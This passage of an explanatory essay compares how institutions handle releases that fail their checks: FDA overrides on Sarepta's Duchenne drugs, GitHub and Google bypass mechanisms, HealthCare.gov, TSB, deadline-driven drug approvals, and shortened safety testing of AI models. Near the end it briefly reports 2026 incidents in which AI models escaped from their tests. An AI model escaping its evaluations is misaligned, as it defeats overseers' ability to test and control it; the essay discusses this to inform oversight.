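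In August 2026, almost ten years after eteplirsen's approval, Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) still said that the drug's continued approval may depend on confirming that it helps patients. A confirmatory trial of golodirsen and another related drug missed its main goal in 2025, but Sarepta has asked the FDA to give both drugs full approval, partly on the basis of other evidence.

### Elevidys

Sarepta's next Duchenne treatment, Elevidys, uses a virus to deliver a gene for a miniature version of dystrophin. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, twice overruled his reviewers on it.

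In June 2023 Marks, the director of CBER, granted accelerated approval to a muscular dystrophy gene therapy for boys aged four and five who could still walk. An advisory committee had voted 8–6 in favour, though Marks acknowledged that even some members who voted yes doubted the clinical evidence, according to FDAnews' *CBER Director Says Muscular Dystrophy Gene Therapy Deserved Accelerated Approval*. BioPharma Dive reported that the FDA published his memo the day after the approval.

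A larger trial then compared Elevidys with a placebo in 125 boys aged four to seven. Its primary endpoint, the main result that Sarepta had chosen in advance, was the change after a year in a score for movements such as standing and jumping. The trial missed that endpoint: boys on Elevidys did better by 0.65 points on a 34-point scale, a difference that could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.24).

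In June 2024 Marks nevertheless gave Elevidys full approval for patients aged four and older who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. In his second memo, *Center Director Decisional Memo* (2024), he wrote that the trial "failed to meet its primary endpoint" and explained why he found the rest of the evidence convincing. After accounting for their times at the start of the trial, boys on Elevidys got up from the floor 0.64 seconds faster than those on placebo and covered 10 metres 0.42 seconds faster. The FDA had accepted time to rise from the floor as the main measure for another Duchenne drug.

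Looking at other results after the main one fails has the same weakness as taking extra looks at the data, because each result is another chance of a positive finding by luck. But luck is not a very good explanation for the difference in time to rise, where *p* was 0.0025, or 0.025 after a strict correction for ten such tests. Whether a difference of 0.64 seconds matters to a boy's life is harder to judge, and reasonable experts can disagree.

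Because the memo is public, anyone can check its arguments, and at least one number in it is wrong. Marks gave the improvement in rising speed as 0.4 rises per second and compared it with 0.023, which researchers consider the smallest important change. But the memo's confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.02 to 0.07, so he probably meant 0.04. That would still be above 0.023, but less than twice as large, instead of about 17 times.

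The evidence for patients who could not walk was much weaker. Marks had data on eight of them, and arm function scores for only six. Those six lost 3.8 points, while 54 untreated patients in a separate study had lost 6.3. Marks acknowledged that safety data for this group were limited.

#### What happened next

By June 2025, two boys who could not walk had died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, and Sarepta stopped supplying it for such patients. In July, the FDA asked the company to suspend all distribution, citing three deaths. The third patient had a different muscular disease and had received another Sarepta therapy that used the same type of virus, according to Pharmacally. Sarepta at first refused, then paused shipments, and within days resumed them for patients who could walk.

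In November 2025 the FDA withdrew the approval for patients who cannot walk, added its most prominent safety warning, and required Sarepta to follow about 200 treated patients for at least a year (*FDA Approves New Safety Warning and Revised Indication*). Sales fell from $282 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $98 million a year later. By July 2026 Sarepta had lost most of its market value in two years and was appointing a new chief executive (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*).

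In January 2026 Sarepta announced that treated boys in the large trial, who can walk, had done significantly better after three years than patients from outside the trial, including on the score that the trial had missed after one year, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Sarepta Shares Topline Three-Year EMBARK Data for ELEVIDYS in Ambulatory Duchenne Patients* (2026). Sarepta had to use outside patients because the placebo group had received Elevidys after the first year, which makes the evidence weaker. The company is also still trying to restore the approval for patients who cannot walk, and expects the first data from a group of them in early 2027.

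Marks and the reviewers agreed about Elevidys's safety and disagreed about whether it worked, so the deaths do not prove that the reviewers were right. But if he had followed their advice, then given the evidence it had in 2024, the FDA would not have approved the drug for patients who could not walk. By approving it, he took a risk with a group he said he knew little about.

### The case for overruling the reviewers

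Marks argued that a boy with Duchenne cannot wait for a perfect trial, because the muscle he loses while waiting will not come back. A small improvement might let him keep climbing stairs. Marks also pointed out that the FDA had approved drugs that missed the main goal of their trials. If officials could never approve such drugs, a poor choice of measure at the start of a trial could keep a useful drug from patients for years. That mistake would also hurt families, though it would attract less attention than a death from an approved drug.

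Califf sided with Woodcock partly because he did not want a political appointee to interfere in drug approvals, Pink Sheet reported. This is a good principle, and it would also guard against a commissioner who wanted to force a bad drug through. But it left the staff's appeal with little chance, because Califf, who heard it, was reluctant to substitute his own judgement for Woodcock's.

Patients' need is a persuasive reason to accept more uncertainty about a drug, but it is not evidence that the drug works. Desperate families can suffer from false hope, side effects and the loss of a chance to join a better trial. Accelerated approval is a reasonable compromise only if the company finishes the confirmatory trial promptly, which did not happen with eteplirsen, and the FDA acts on a bad result.

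### Why outsiders can judge these decisions

Critics could attack Marks's decisions because the FDA's own documents showed what he had done. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the expanded approval, quoted the FDA's clinical review, according to which Marks was approving the application by "overriding" others at the agency. Outsiders have no comparable record for GPT-6 Astra.

The difference is partly legal. Since 2007 Congress has required the FDA to publish its file on a newly approved type of drug, including a summary that notes disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. A director who disagrees with the summary must write a separate review. Managers may not alter a reviewer's finished work, so they cannot remove an objection by asking for a softer draft once the reviewer has signed the review.

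Publication did not stop any of these officials. Marks signed his second override a year after the FDA published his first. But when the two boys died in 2025, doctors and families could look up in the published records who had approved Elevidys for patients like the boys and what evidence he had relied on, and see that he had known the safety data were limited.

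## How do software teams handle a release that fails its checks?

Large software companies change their code too many times a day for a committee to study each change the way the FDA studies a drug. Engineers have instead built the release gate into their tools, which run the tests, block any change that fails, and usually keep a log if somebody forces the change through.

### Automatic checks and who can skip them

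A software team builds its product from a main copy of its code. Developers work on separate copies, then ask to merge those changes into the main one. On GitHub, a site where many teams store their code, a team can require certain tests to pass before a merge, and GitHub blocks the merge if any of them fails.

By default, these rules do not apply to a project's administrators, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. An administrator can therefore bypass a failed check that would stop an ordinary developer, unless the team changes a setting to apply the rules to administrators too.

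On GitHub, a change can also satisfy the rule requiring a test without passing the test, so nobody has to override the rule. GitHub lets a change proceed if a required test was skipped. Anyone with permission to edit the code can also mark a test as passed, unless the team has specified which program must report the result.

People may approve one version of the software and release a different one. To prevent this, a team can set GitHub to cancel an approval automatically if a developer changes the code afterwards. An AI company could make its safety group's recommendation lapse in the same way if engineers retrained the model.

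When an administrator forces a change through, GitHub logs the event. According to Panther's *GitHub Audit logs queries*, a guide from a security monitoring company, the log shows that someone bypassed the rules but not what they did while bypassing them, so investigators have to search for that person's other actions at around the same time. Datadog's *GitHub a branch protection requirement was overridden by a repository administrator* describes a monitoring rule that detects these overrides. The first step it gives the security team is to check whether the change was authorised.

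In September 2025, GitHub added a second way to bypass a project's rules. The older way requires a deliberate act and leaves prominent signs in the records, but GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) explains that a person or program with the new "exempt" status skips the rules silently. GitHub intends this status for trusted automated programs, such as those that move large amounts of code. There is a reasonable case for it, because thousands of routine entries could make the one that matters hard to find. But reviewers who rely on prominent signs in the records will miss anything an exempt person does, so they also need to check who is on the exempt list.

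### Break-glass access

Sometimes a team needs to release code that has not passed its checks. If a fault has taken a service offline, waiting for a full review of the repair could do more harm than releasing the repair without one. Engineers call an emergency override "break-glass" access, after fire alarms behind glass panes.

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how the company handled failed checks in May 2024. Before Borg, the system that runs Google's software across its data centres, starts a program, it checks that the code came from the approved store, which generally means a second engineer has reviewed it. In an emergency, a developer can override the check by setting a flag and writing a justification. Google then logs the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies its central security team and the team that owns the service.

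At Google, a developer can make an emergency release first, and other people review the decision afterwards. Google also checks running programs against the current rules at least once a day and alerts the owners of any that do not comply, so an emergency release keeps causing alerts until someone deals with it. The rules are harder to loosen quietly than an AI company's safety framework, because changing them means changing code, which also needs a review.

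Google sells a similar gate to its customers, though its records are sometimes weaker. On Cloud Run, a blocked developer must click "Breakglass" and type a justification to override the gate, according to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (Cloud Run)*. On GKE and Distributed Cloud, the developer adds a label that reads "true", and the instructions in Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* don't include a step for giving a reason. Both versions log the override. Google's security service can also report an override as a possible threat, under the heading *Defense Evasion*, because an intruder might use the same route.

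Google Cloud warns that if a developer writes the override for a failed check directly into the service's settings, every later release may bypass the check too, with the original justification attached. The log would be complete but misleading, because a reason someone typed during an outage in March could appear beside an unrelated release in June.

### Google's error budget

The gates above apply to one change at a time. An error budget, a method Google developed, limits the total failure a team may cause before it has to stop releasing new features.

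The team first sets a reliability target below 100%, because each further gain costs more and slows development. With a target of 99.9%, the service may fail for 0.1% of the time, which gives the team a budget of 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month. A target of 99.99% would allow only 4.3 minutes. The team can use this budget for whatever risks it likes, but feature releases stop once it runs out.

Small faults that nobody notices individually may use up part of the budget. Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, work through examples in which these faults use up half of it, which would leave about 21.6 minutes a month for everything else.

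*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a template published by Google, limits how many failures an imaginary phone game may have over four weeks. If players' phones send a million requests in that time, the policy allows the game to leave 1,000 unanswered. After the 1,001st failure, the team halts all changes and releases until the service is back within its target. It may still release security fixes and repairs for the most urgent class of fault, for which engineers drop all other work.

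If the team's own bug used up the budget, its engineers must also stop developing features and work on reliability. If the cause was outside the team, such as a company-wide network fault, they may keep developing features, although the template does not exempt them from the release freeze. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review, with at least one top-priority task to fix the cause.

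The chief technology officer settles disputes about the calculation or what the policy requires. Thurgood does not limit the number of urgent fixes during a freeze, so a team in a hurry has a reason to call its work urgent.

A freeze can also last longer than a company will tolerate. If a 50-minute outage on 1 June puts a service over its budget for a rolling 30-day window, the service stays over budget until 1 July, even if it works perfectly in between. Google Cloud (2018) concedes that a month-long freeze "may not be acceptable" and suggests that the team at least slow its releases drastically. The supposedly automatic rule is therefore open to negotiation after the worst outages.

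The reliability target can also change. Google's *Implementing SLOs* says the target's owner should have the power to trade reliability against new features, and that in a large organisation the owner is normally the product manager. The product manager is likely to want the features. Still, with an error budget, engineers and managers agree in advance how much failure is too much and what will follow, so they do not have to argue after an outage about whether it was serious.

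### HealthCare.gov

Automated gates handle routine changes, but for a large launch, an organisation usually asks a senior person to sign off. The US government did this with HealthCare.gov, the website where Americans could buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) was responsible for the site, which was due to open on 1 October 2013.

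Federal rules required a senior official to sign an "authority to operate" before the site could open, accepting responsibility for its security risks. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, CMS's own guide called for officials to refuse authorisation if high-risk weaknesses found in testing were still open or if the security assessment was missing.

CMS had already departed from that guide once. On 3 September its chief information officer, Tony Trenkle, authorised two smaller parts of the system with two high-risk weaknesses still open, because the agency had a plan to fix them. When CMS found that it could not fix them by October, it took those parts offline, in keeping with the condition attached to the approval.

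The main part of the site was harder to delay. Its builders were still changing it, so the security contractor could not test all the protections in one complete version. Teresa Fryer, the agency's chief information security officer, later testified that she had advised Trenkle on 20 September to refuse authorisation. Three days later, staff briefed the chief operating officer, Michelle Snyder, without Fryer present. One slide listed a temporary authorisation, with a plan to reduce the risk, as the recommendation. Fryer said this was not her recommendation.

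Her testimony comes from the House Oversight Committee's *CMS Officials Launched HealthCare.gov Against Warning of Agency's Top Cybersecurity Official* (2013), a press release from the committee's Republican majority, which opposed the health law. The committee chose which parts of her testimony to quote. But the department's own inspector general (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2017) also found that the security chief had objected in the last days before the launch.

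Marilyn Tavenner, the head of CMS, signed a six-month authorisation on 27 September. It stated that the incomplete testing "constitutes a risk that must be accepted and mitigated". CMS had to monitor the site continuously and complete a full security test, covering all three of the site's main parts, within 60 to 90 days of the launch. Fryer refused to sign the authorisation but signed a separate page acknowledging the risk. That page had no place to record whether she agreed with the launch.

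Trenkle normally signed, but this decision went to Tavenner. According to the inspector general, Tavenner, Trenkle and Snyder decided that the security concerns and the site's high profile called for someone more senior. That would resemble the armed forces' practice of sending greater risks to higher ranks. In an email that the committee published, a contractor gave a less flattering explanation: Fryer and then Trenkle would not endorse the launch, so the decision fell to Tavenner. The email is second-hand, and both accounts could be partly true.

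The record contains an unusually frank admission that the compensating controls were weak. ThinkAdvisor's *HealthCare.gov security issues surface* (2013) quotes a page stating that the plan "does not reduce the risk" to the website itself on opening day. The extra monitoring and later tests would protect the wider system and find weaknesses sooner, but the first users would still enter their personal details into a site that nobody had fully tested.

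The site failed within two hours of opening, and only six people managed to choose an insurance plan on the first day. Faulty code and too little capacity caused the failure, not the security risk that Tavenner had accepted. CMS had also never finished testing whether the site's parts worked together. Officials had written a careful waiver for the incomplete security testing, but the inspector general found that staff did not seem to regard the other unfinished testing as a dire problem, and that the agency's leaders never formally discussed a delay.

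CMS only partly kept its promise on security. GAO found that it tested the enrolment part of the site in December, within the deadline, but not the parts for managing insurance plans and payments, which it had not finished building or put online. Fryer then told Congress that she would support a new authorisation, according to Security Magazine's *HealthCare.gov reportedly passes security testing*. Trenkle's office issued a full one-year authorisation the following March. The later result does not show that Fryer was wrong in September, because she had objected to launching before anyone knew the result. The waiver had an expiry date and a named signatory, and it required CMS to complete a test, so Congress could check whether the agency had done what it promised.

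### TSB

The British bank TSB left no such record of its most important decision. TSB had split from Lloyds Banking Group but still used Lloyds' computers. TSB's new Spanish owner, Sabadell, wanted to move the bank's 5.2 million customers to a system built by its technology subsidiary, SABIS. Most of the move would happen over one weekend in April 2018, and TSB could not realistically reverse it afterwards.

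The new system ran in two data centres at once, so that one could keep working if the other failed. TSB planned to test both together under heavy use. In the weeks before the move, SABIS proposed testing only one, and TSB's technology staff agreed. They did not take the proposal to the bank's committee for such decisions. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, found that the staff had made the decision informally and that it "was not documented, and was not escalated" (*Final Notice*, 2022).

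According to the regulator, they considered the choice purely technical, did not see it as a risk, and had not meant to hide a danger. They had also worried that testing across both live data centres would carry its own risks. Because they did not recognise that a safeguard was missing, nobody considered how to compensate for it.

On 18 April, TSB's board considered a 972-page memo containing a recommendation to proceed, statements of readiness from each department, and opinions from the risk and audit teams. The final test report, which had arrived the afternoon before, noted that one set of tests had not covered both data centres, but the shorter memo on testing did not explicitly mention this. SABIS had also written that it was confident it was ready. The PRA found that parts of this assurance were good intentions or expectations rather than statements about work that SABIS and its suppliers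 had completed.

The board approved the next steps. The data moved across safely, but customers could not reliably reach their accounts. The two data centres were supposed to be identical, but engineers had set them up differently in some respects, which the omitted test might have revealed. Up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for weeks, according to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*.

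The law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB commissioned to investigate, concluded in 2019 that the system had not been ready for all of the bank's customers and that SABIS had not been ready to run it. The firm criticised the board for a lack of "common sense" and for not challenging executives enough, but found that the board had received poor information. QA Financial reported that the system had more than 2,000 known defects when it opened, but the directors had heard of about 800. According to Computer Weekly, nobody had shown them a full set of alternatives to moving nearly all customers at once.

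The bank published the review in full and disputed parts of it. TSB (2019) argued that the board had relied on nine successful rehearsals and early moves, a trial with more than 1,600 employees, and written assurances, all indicating that the bank was ready. The former chief executive blamed SABIS, saying that if the findings were right, the company had "rolled the dice" and kept the decision about the test from him and the board (Scottish Financial Review, *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report*, 2019). In the PRA's account, SABIS was not solely to blame, because TSB's own staff had accepted the proposal.

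In December 2022, two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million, reduced from £69.5 million because the bank settled, according to the Bank of England. *Managing migration and go live risk* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023) reports that TSB also paid customers about £32.7 million in redress. In April 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2023). According to the law firm Freshfields, the PRA criticised him for, among other things, not thinking enough about whether to investigate further before he gave the board his assurance.

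The PRA could punish a named executive without a signed waiver for the missing test, because he had a defined legal duty as a senior manager and had personally assured the board. But it took almost five years and an investigation after a public failure to establish facts that a one-page record could have shown the board in April 2018.

### Does approval by an outside board help?

TSB's board approved a system that failed, and research on ordinary software suggests that such approvals often achieve little. DORA, a research group now part of Google, surveys software workers about how their teams operate. In their 2018 book *Accelerate*, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported that teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board released changes more slowly and less often, and took longer to recover from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' did.

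One likely reason is that a distant board knows less about a change than the people who wrote it. Slow approval also encourages developers to release many changes together, which makes a fault harder to find. The authors recommend that colleagues review each other's code and that automated tests reject bad changes, which is roughly what GitHub's and Google's gates do.

The finding is a correlation based on what people said about their own teams. Companies with fragile systems may set up approval boards because they have had failures, which would make the boards look less useful than they are. More importantly, the researchers measured the share of changes that harmed a service and needed a repair, so a broken button counts the same as a week-long banking failure.

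Such a measure can easily miss a rare disaster. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year, of which one in ten fails and one in 10,000 causes a disaster. It would have about 100 failures a year and one disaster a decade. If a review board prevented half of the disasters and nothing else, the failure rate would fall from 10% to 9.995%. No survey could detect that difference, even though the board might be well worth having.

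Delay also matters less for an AI model than for routine code. Spending a week reviewing each of a few major models a year cannot paralyse a company the way a week's delay to each of 1,000 changes can. The boards in DORA's surveys mostly read requests from other people, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own experiments on GPT-6 Astra. The DORA result is therefore a good argument against sending a thick file to people who cannot test its claims, as TSB did, but much weaker evidence against independent testing.

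### Releases that cannot be undone

Most software teams can let people release first and review later because they can restore the previous version. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in about a day. TSB could not roll back, which is one reason its missing test had such serious consequences.

An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or add a filter. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it can delete its own copy and release a safer version, but people can keep using the old one, remove its safeguards and pass it on. A review the morning after release would help only with the next model. Even a company that keeps its weights private cannot take back dangerous instructions that a user has already read.

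The error budget has a similar limit because it counts failures after they have reached users. An AI company could reasonably set a budget for outages or for refusals of harmless questions, but not for help with biological weapons, where the first failure might kill thousands of people.

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can keep some of the benefit of rollback by first offering the model only on its own computers. Over several months, it might learn how people misuse the model, and fix the model or cancel the release before anyone downloads the weights. But this would not reveal what outsiders could do by retraining the model, so the developer would have to try retraining it in its own tests before publishing.

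## Do gates hold when a deadline is close?

NASA launched Challenger and the US government opened HealthCare.gov under deadline pressure. Failures like these cannot show whether deadlines weaken gates in general, because investigators rarely study the rushed releases that went well. Researchers need to compare the outcomes of many decisions, some made close to a deadline and some not. Drug regulators come closest to providing the records for that comparison.

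### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. It had six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and twelve months for the rest, cut to ten in 1997. If it missed the deadline on more than 10% of applications, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

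*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) traced the review times of 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once the FDA had deadlines, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four, and the rate dropped again after the deadline. Approvals of other drugs bunched at month twelve, then at month ten after the deadline moved. Neither pattern existed before 1992, so the deadlines almost certainly caused the bunching.

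It is harder to establish whether the rush made the decisions worse. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted drugs that left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most prominent kind. The FDA pointed out mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted missing "four or five" warnings but said the agency's records had errors too. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

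Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few missed warnings made a large difference. Still, chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time.

Carpenter and colleagues (2012) studied 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. The withdrawal figure probably rests on very few drugs. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that only three of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 were later withdrawn. The study behind that count also found more safety problems among drugs approved near a deadline.

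The main rival explanation is that reviewers decide the easy applications early and leave the doubtful ones until close to the deadline. Those doubtful drugs might cause more problems however long the review lasted. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience, but they could not adjust for everything that might worry a reviewer.

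Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, concluded that these later problems could not be detected during a review and so might be unavoidable. Co-author Clark Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had replied to Carpenter in 2008. If they are right, an extra month would rarely reveal that a drug was dangerous, but it could still help reviewers settle the dose and the warnings on the label. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that this work, which comes late in a review, suffers most when time is short.

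### December and the days before a holiday

People also rush to meet deadlines that nobody has officially set. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020; a working paper published in a journal the next year) examined 3,312 drug approvals in the United States and 4,871 in Europe and Asia, going back to 1980. December accounted for 15% of the US approvals and 21% of the others, compared with the 8.5% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year.

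US approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals in the week before Lunar New Year. Neither holiday had this effect in regions that don't celebrate it. An official quota is an unlikely cause, since the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators want to finish pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December later drew about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved at other times of the year. The European estimate is 2.9 times its standard error, which is strong evidence. The American estimate is 1.95 times its standard error, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. The effect remained in the American data after adjusting for drug use, which matters because drugs taken by more people attract more reports.

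Cohen and colleagues tested two other explanations and found support for neither. The December drugs were no more novel than the others, which suggests that regulators were not saving their hardest cases for the end of the year. Drugs whose official deadline fell in December did not cause more safety problems, which counts against the idea that companies timed weak applications to reach a busy reviewer.

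Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the EU. The lower figure comes from multiplying 77 December approvals by 1,200 reports per drug, then by the 20% increase, then by the 7.6% of reports that involve a death. This assumes the drug caused each extra death, although the people who filed the reports only named it as the main suspect. The estimate also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a good drug sooner. They acknowledge that faster approval could help patients overall if regulators are normally too cautious, but that would be a reason to relax the standard all year, not just in December.

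One proposal is a "holding tank" for drugs approved at the end of a month or year or just before a long holiday. Regulators would review each drug again after the rush, for example in early January, before the company could sell it.

Neither group of researchers shows that an official waived a failed test. They studied only approved drugs, partly because rejection dates are not available, so they can't tell whether officials also hurry rejections to meet deadlines. Their evidence suggests that when time is short, officials decide some close cases differently or approve drugs with worse labels.

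### Alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have measured how often people override a gate, but not whether they do it more when a deadline is close. When a doctor prescribes a drug, a computer may warn of a clash with another drug, an allergy, or too high a dose. In most systems, the doctor can override the warning.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Newer reviews of drug interaction alerts found similar rates. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found an override rate of 90%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and put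 the rate at about 80%.

One cause is the number of alerts. In two Saudi hospitals, computers produced more than three alerts for every medicine ordered for an inpatient, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Staff overrode 95% of the alerts and often recorded no reason. People can't think carefully about that many warnings all day, so they learn to click past them.

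Many overrides are correct, however. Pharmacists and doctors who checked samples judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study and the type of alert. Overrides of allergy warnings were usually right, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble.

A high share of correct overrides can hide serious mistakes. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and the computer flags 9 of them and 99 of the 990 safe ones. A doctor who dismisses all 108 alerts without reading them will be right 92% of the time but will miss all 9 dangerous prescriptions that were flagged. Only five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at whether inappropriate overrides harmed patients, and all five found that they did.

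Hospitals can also make an alert harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital whose computer flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024. The hospital used three levels of alert, much like the levels in HashiCorp's software.

| Level of alert | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
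|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

The hospital chose which errors went in each level, so the level may not explain the whole difference. Doctors might have corrected the worst errors after only a reminder. Still, the gap between 1% and 54% is so large that having to type a reason probably made many doctors reconsider.

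Pharmacists were meant to check the reasons, but if they didn't respond within 30 seconds, the computer let the prescription through. About a fifth of the 1,384 prescriptions sent to a pharmacist timed out. Pharmacists objected to 220 others, but doctors rejected 60 of those objections and nearly always issued the prescription. A second reviewer adds little protection if a lack of response counts as approval and the first person can override an objection.

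An AI company releases only a few major models a year, so its executives are unlikely to get used to failed release tests. The engineers who watch automated monitors, such as OpenAI's for Astra, are more likely to. If nearly every alarm is false, they may start to assume the next one is too.

### How long AI companies test their models

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported that testers squeezed the framework's evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party. One of the Post's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

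A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the paper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted the timing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

In April the team's representative also agreed a fallback plan with executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible, because the company could then keep its launch date even if a test failed. But the team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results, and the plan would be useful only if reviewers had time to notice a problem.

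The deadline reduced the testing that might have found a failure, but as far as is known it did not lead anyone to waive one. The Post reported no failed test, and staff had expected the model to pass.

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester of the models who said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Windows Central notes that GPT-4 was tested for six months and that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

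Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources had also complained that OpenAI tested unfinished versions of its models, which the company said were nearly identical to the ones it released. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework.

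Heidecke's argument works only if automation speeds up the discovery of the flaws that matter. Suppose that each working day of testing has a 5% chance of revealing a particular flaw. The chance of finding it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, within a week, 64% within four weeks, and over 99% within six months. If automation raises the daily chance to 20%, the chance of finding the flaw within a week rises to 67%, about the same as four weeks of testing gave before, so automation can make up for the shorter test. It would not speed up a laboratory trial with human volunteers, which takes months.

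Outside testers have had similarly short periods.

| Model or rule | Who tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, released in 2023 | OpenAI and outside testers | Up to six months |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week |
| o3, 2025 | OpenAI staff and outside testers | Days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days |
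| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators | At least 20 working days for most evaluations |

These periods are not strictly comparable, because a large team can do more in a week than two people can in a month. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which gives the figures for Claude and the EU, explains that outside testers with three weeks or less can look for obvious weaknesses but usually have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat a test that went wrong. A longer period costs more, and the developer may keep changing the model during it, so that the testers end up assessing a version nobody releases.

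Starting evaluations earlier would ease the shortage of time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Anthropic is also expanding its work with outside evaluators, though Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence.

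The public sometimes gets the results late too, as it did with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, though California's law would no longer allow that delay.

No study has yet measured whether deadlines change decisions about AI releases. To repeat the drug studies, researchers would need each model's planned launch date, the dates and results of its tests, and a list of the problems that appeared later. Companies rarely publish the planned date. The sample would also be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like Carpenter's, 15% against 5%, the number of releases needed in each group is about

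(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 137.

That means more than 270 releases in all, half of them rushed. The few leading companies would take many years to release that many major models.

### Competition and the pressures against it

Most AI companies set their own launch dates and can in principle move them, but competition makes this difficult. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026), Helen Toner blamed speed for the 2026 incidents in which models escaped from their tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, saying that companies "are not taking the time to do things well".

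Suppose the invented company believes its model has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion of harm, and that another month of testing would halve that chance. The month would prevent $50 million of expected harm. If the delay costs the company $30 million in lost sales, and nobody else loses anything, waiting is worthwhile for society. But if the company expects to pay for a fifth of any harm, waiting saves it only $10 million, so it has a financial reason to launch. It would gain from waiting only if it expected to pay for more than 60% of the harm.

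Suppose a competitor is about to release a similar model, and the company would lose another $40 million to it by waiting. The delay would then cost the company $70 million in total, so it would do better to launch even if it had to pay for all the harm. Society as a whole would not lose the extra $40 million, because the competitor would gain it. If both companies had to wait, neither would lose customers to the other.

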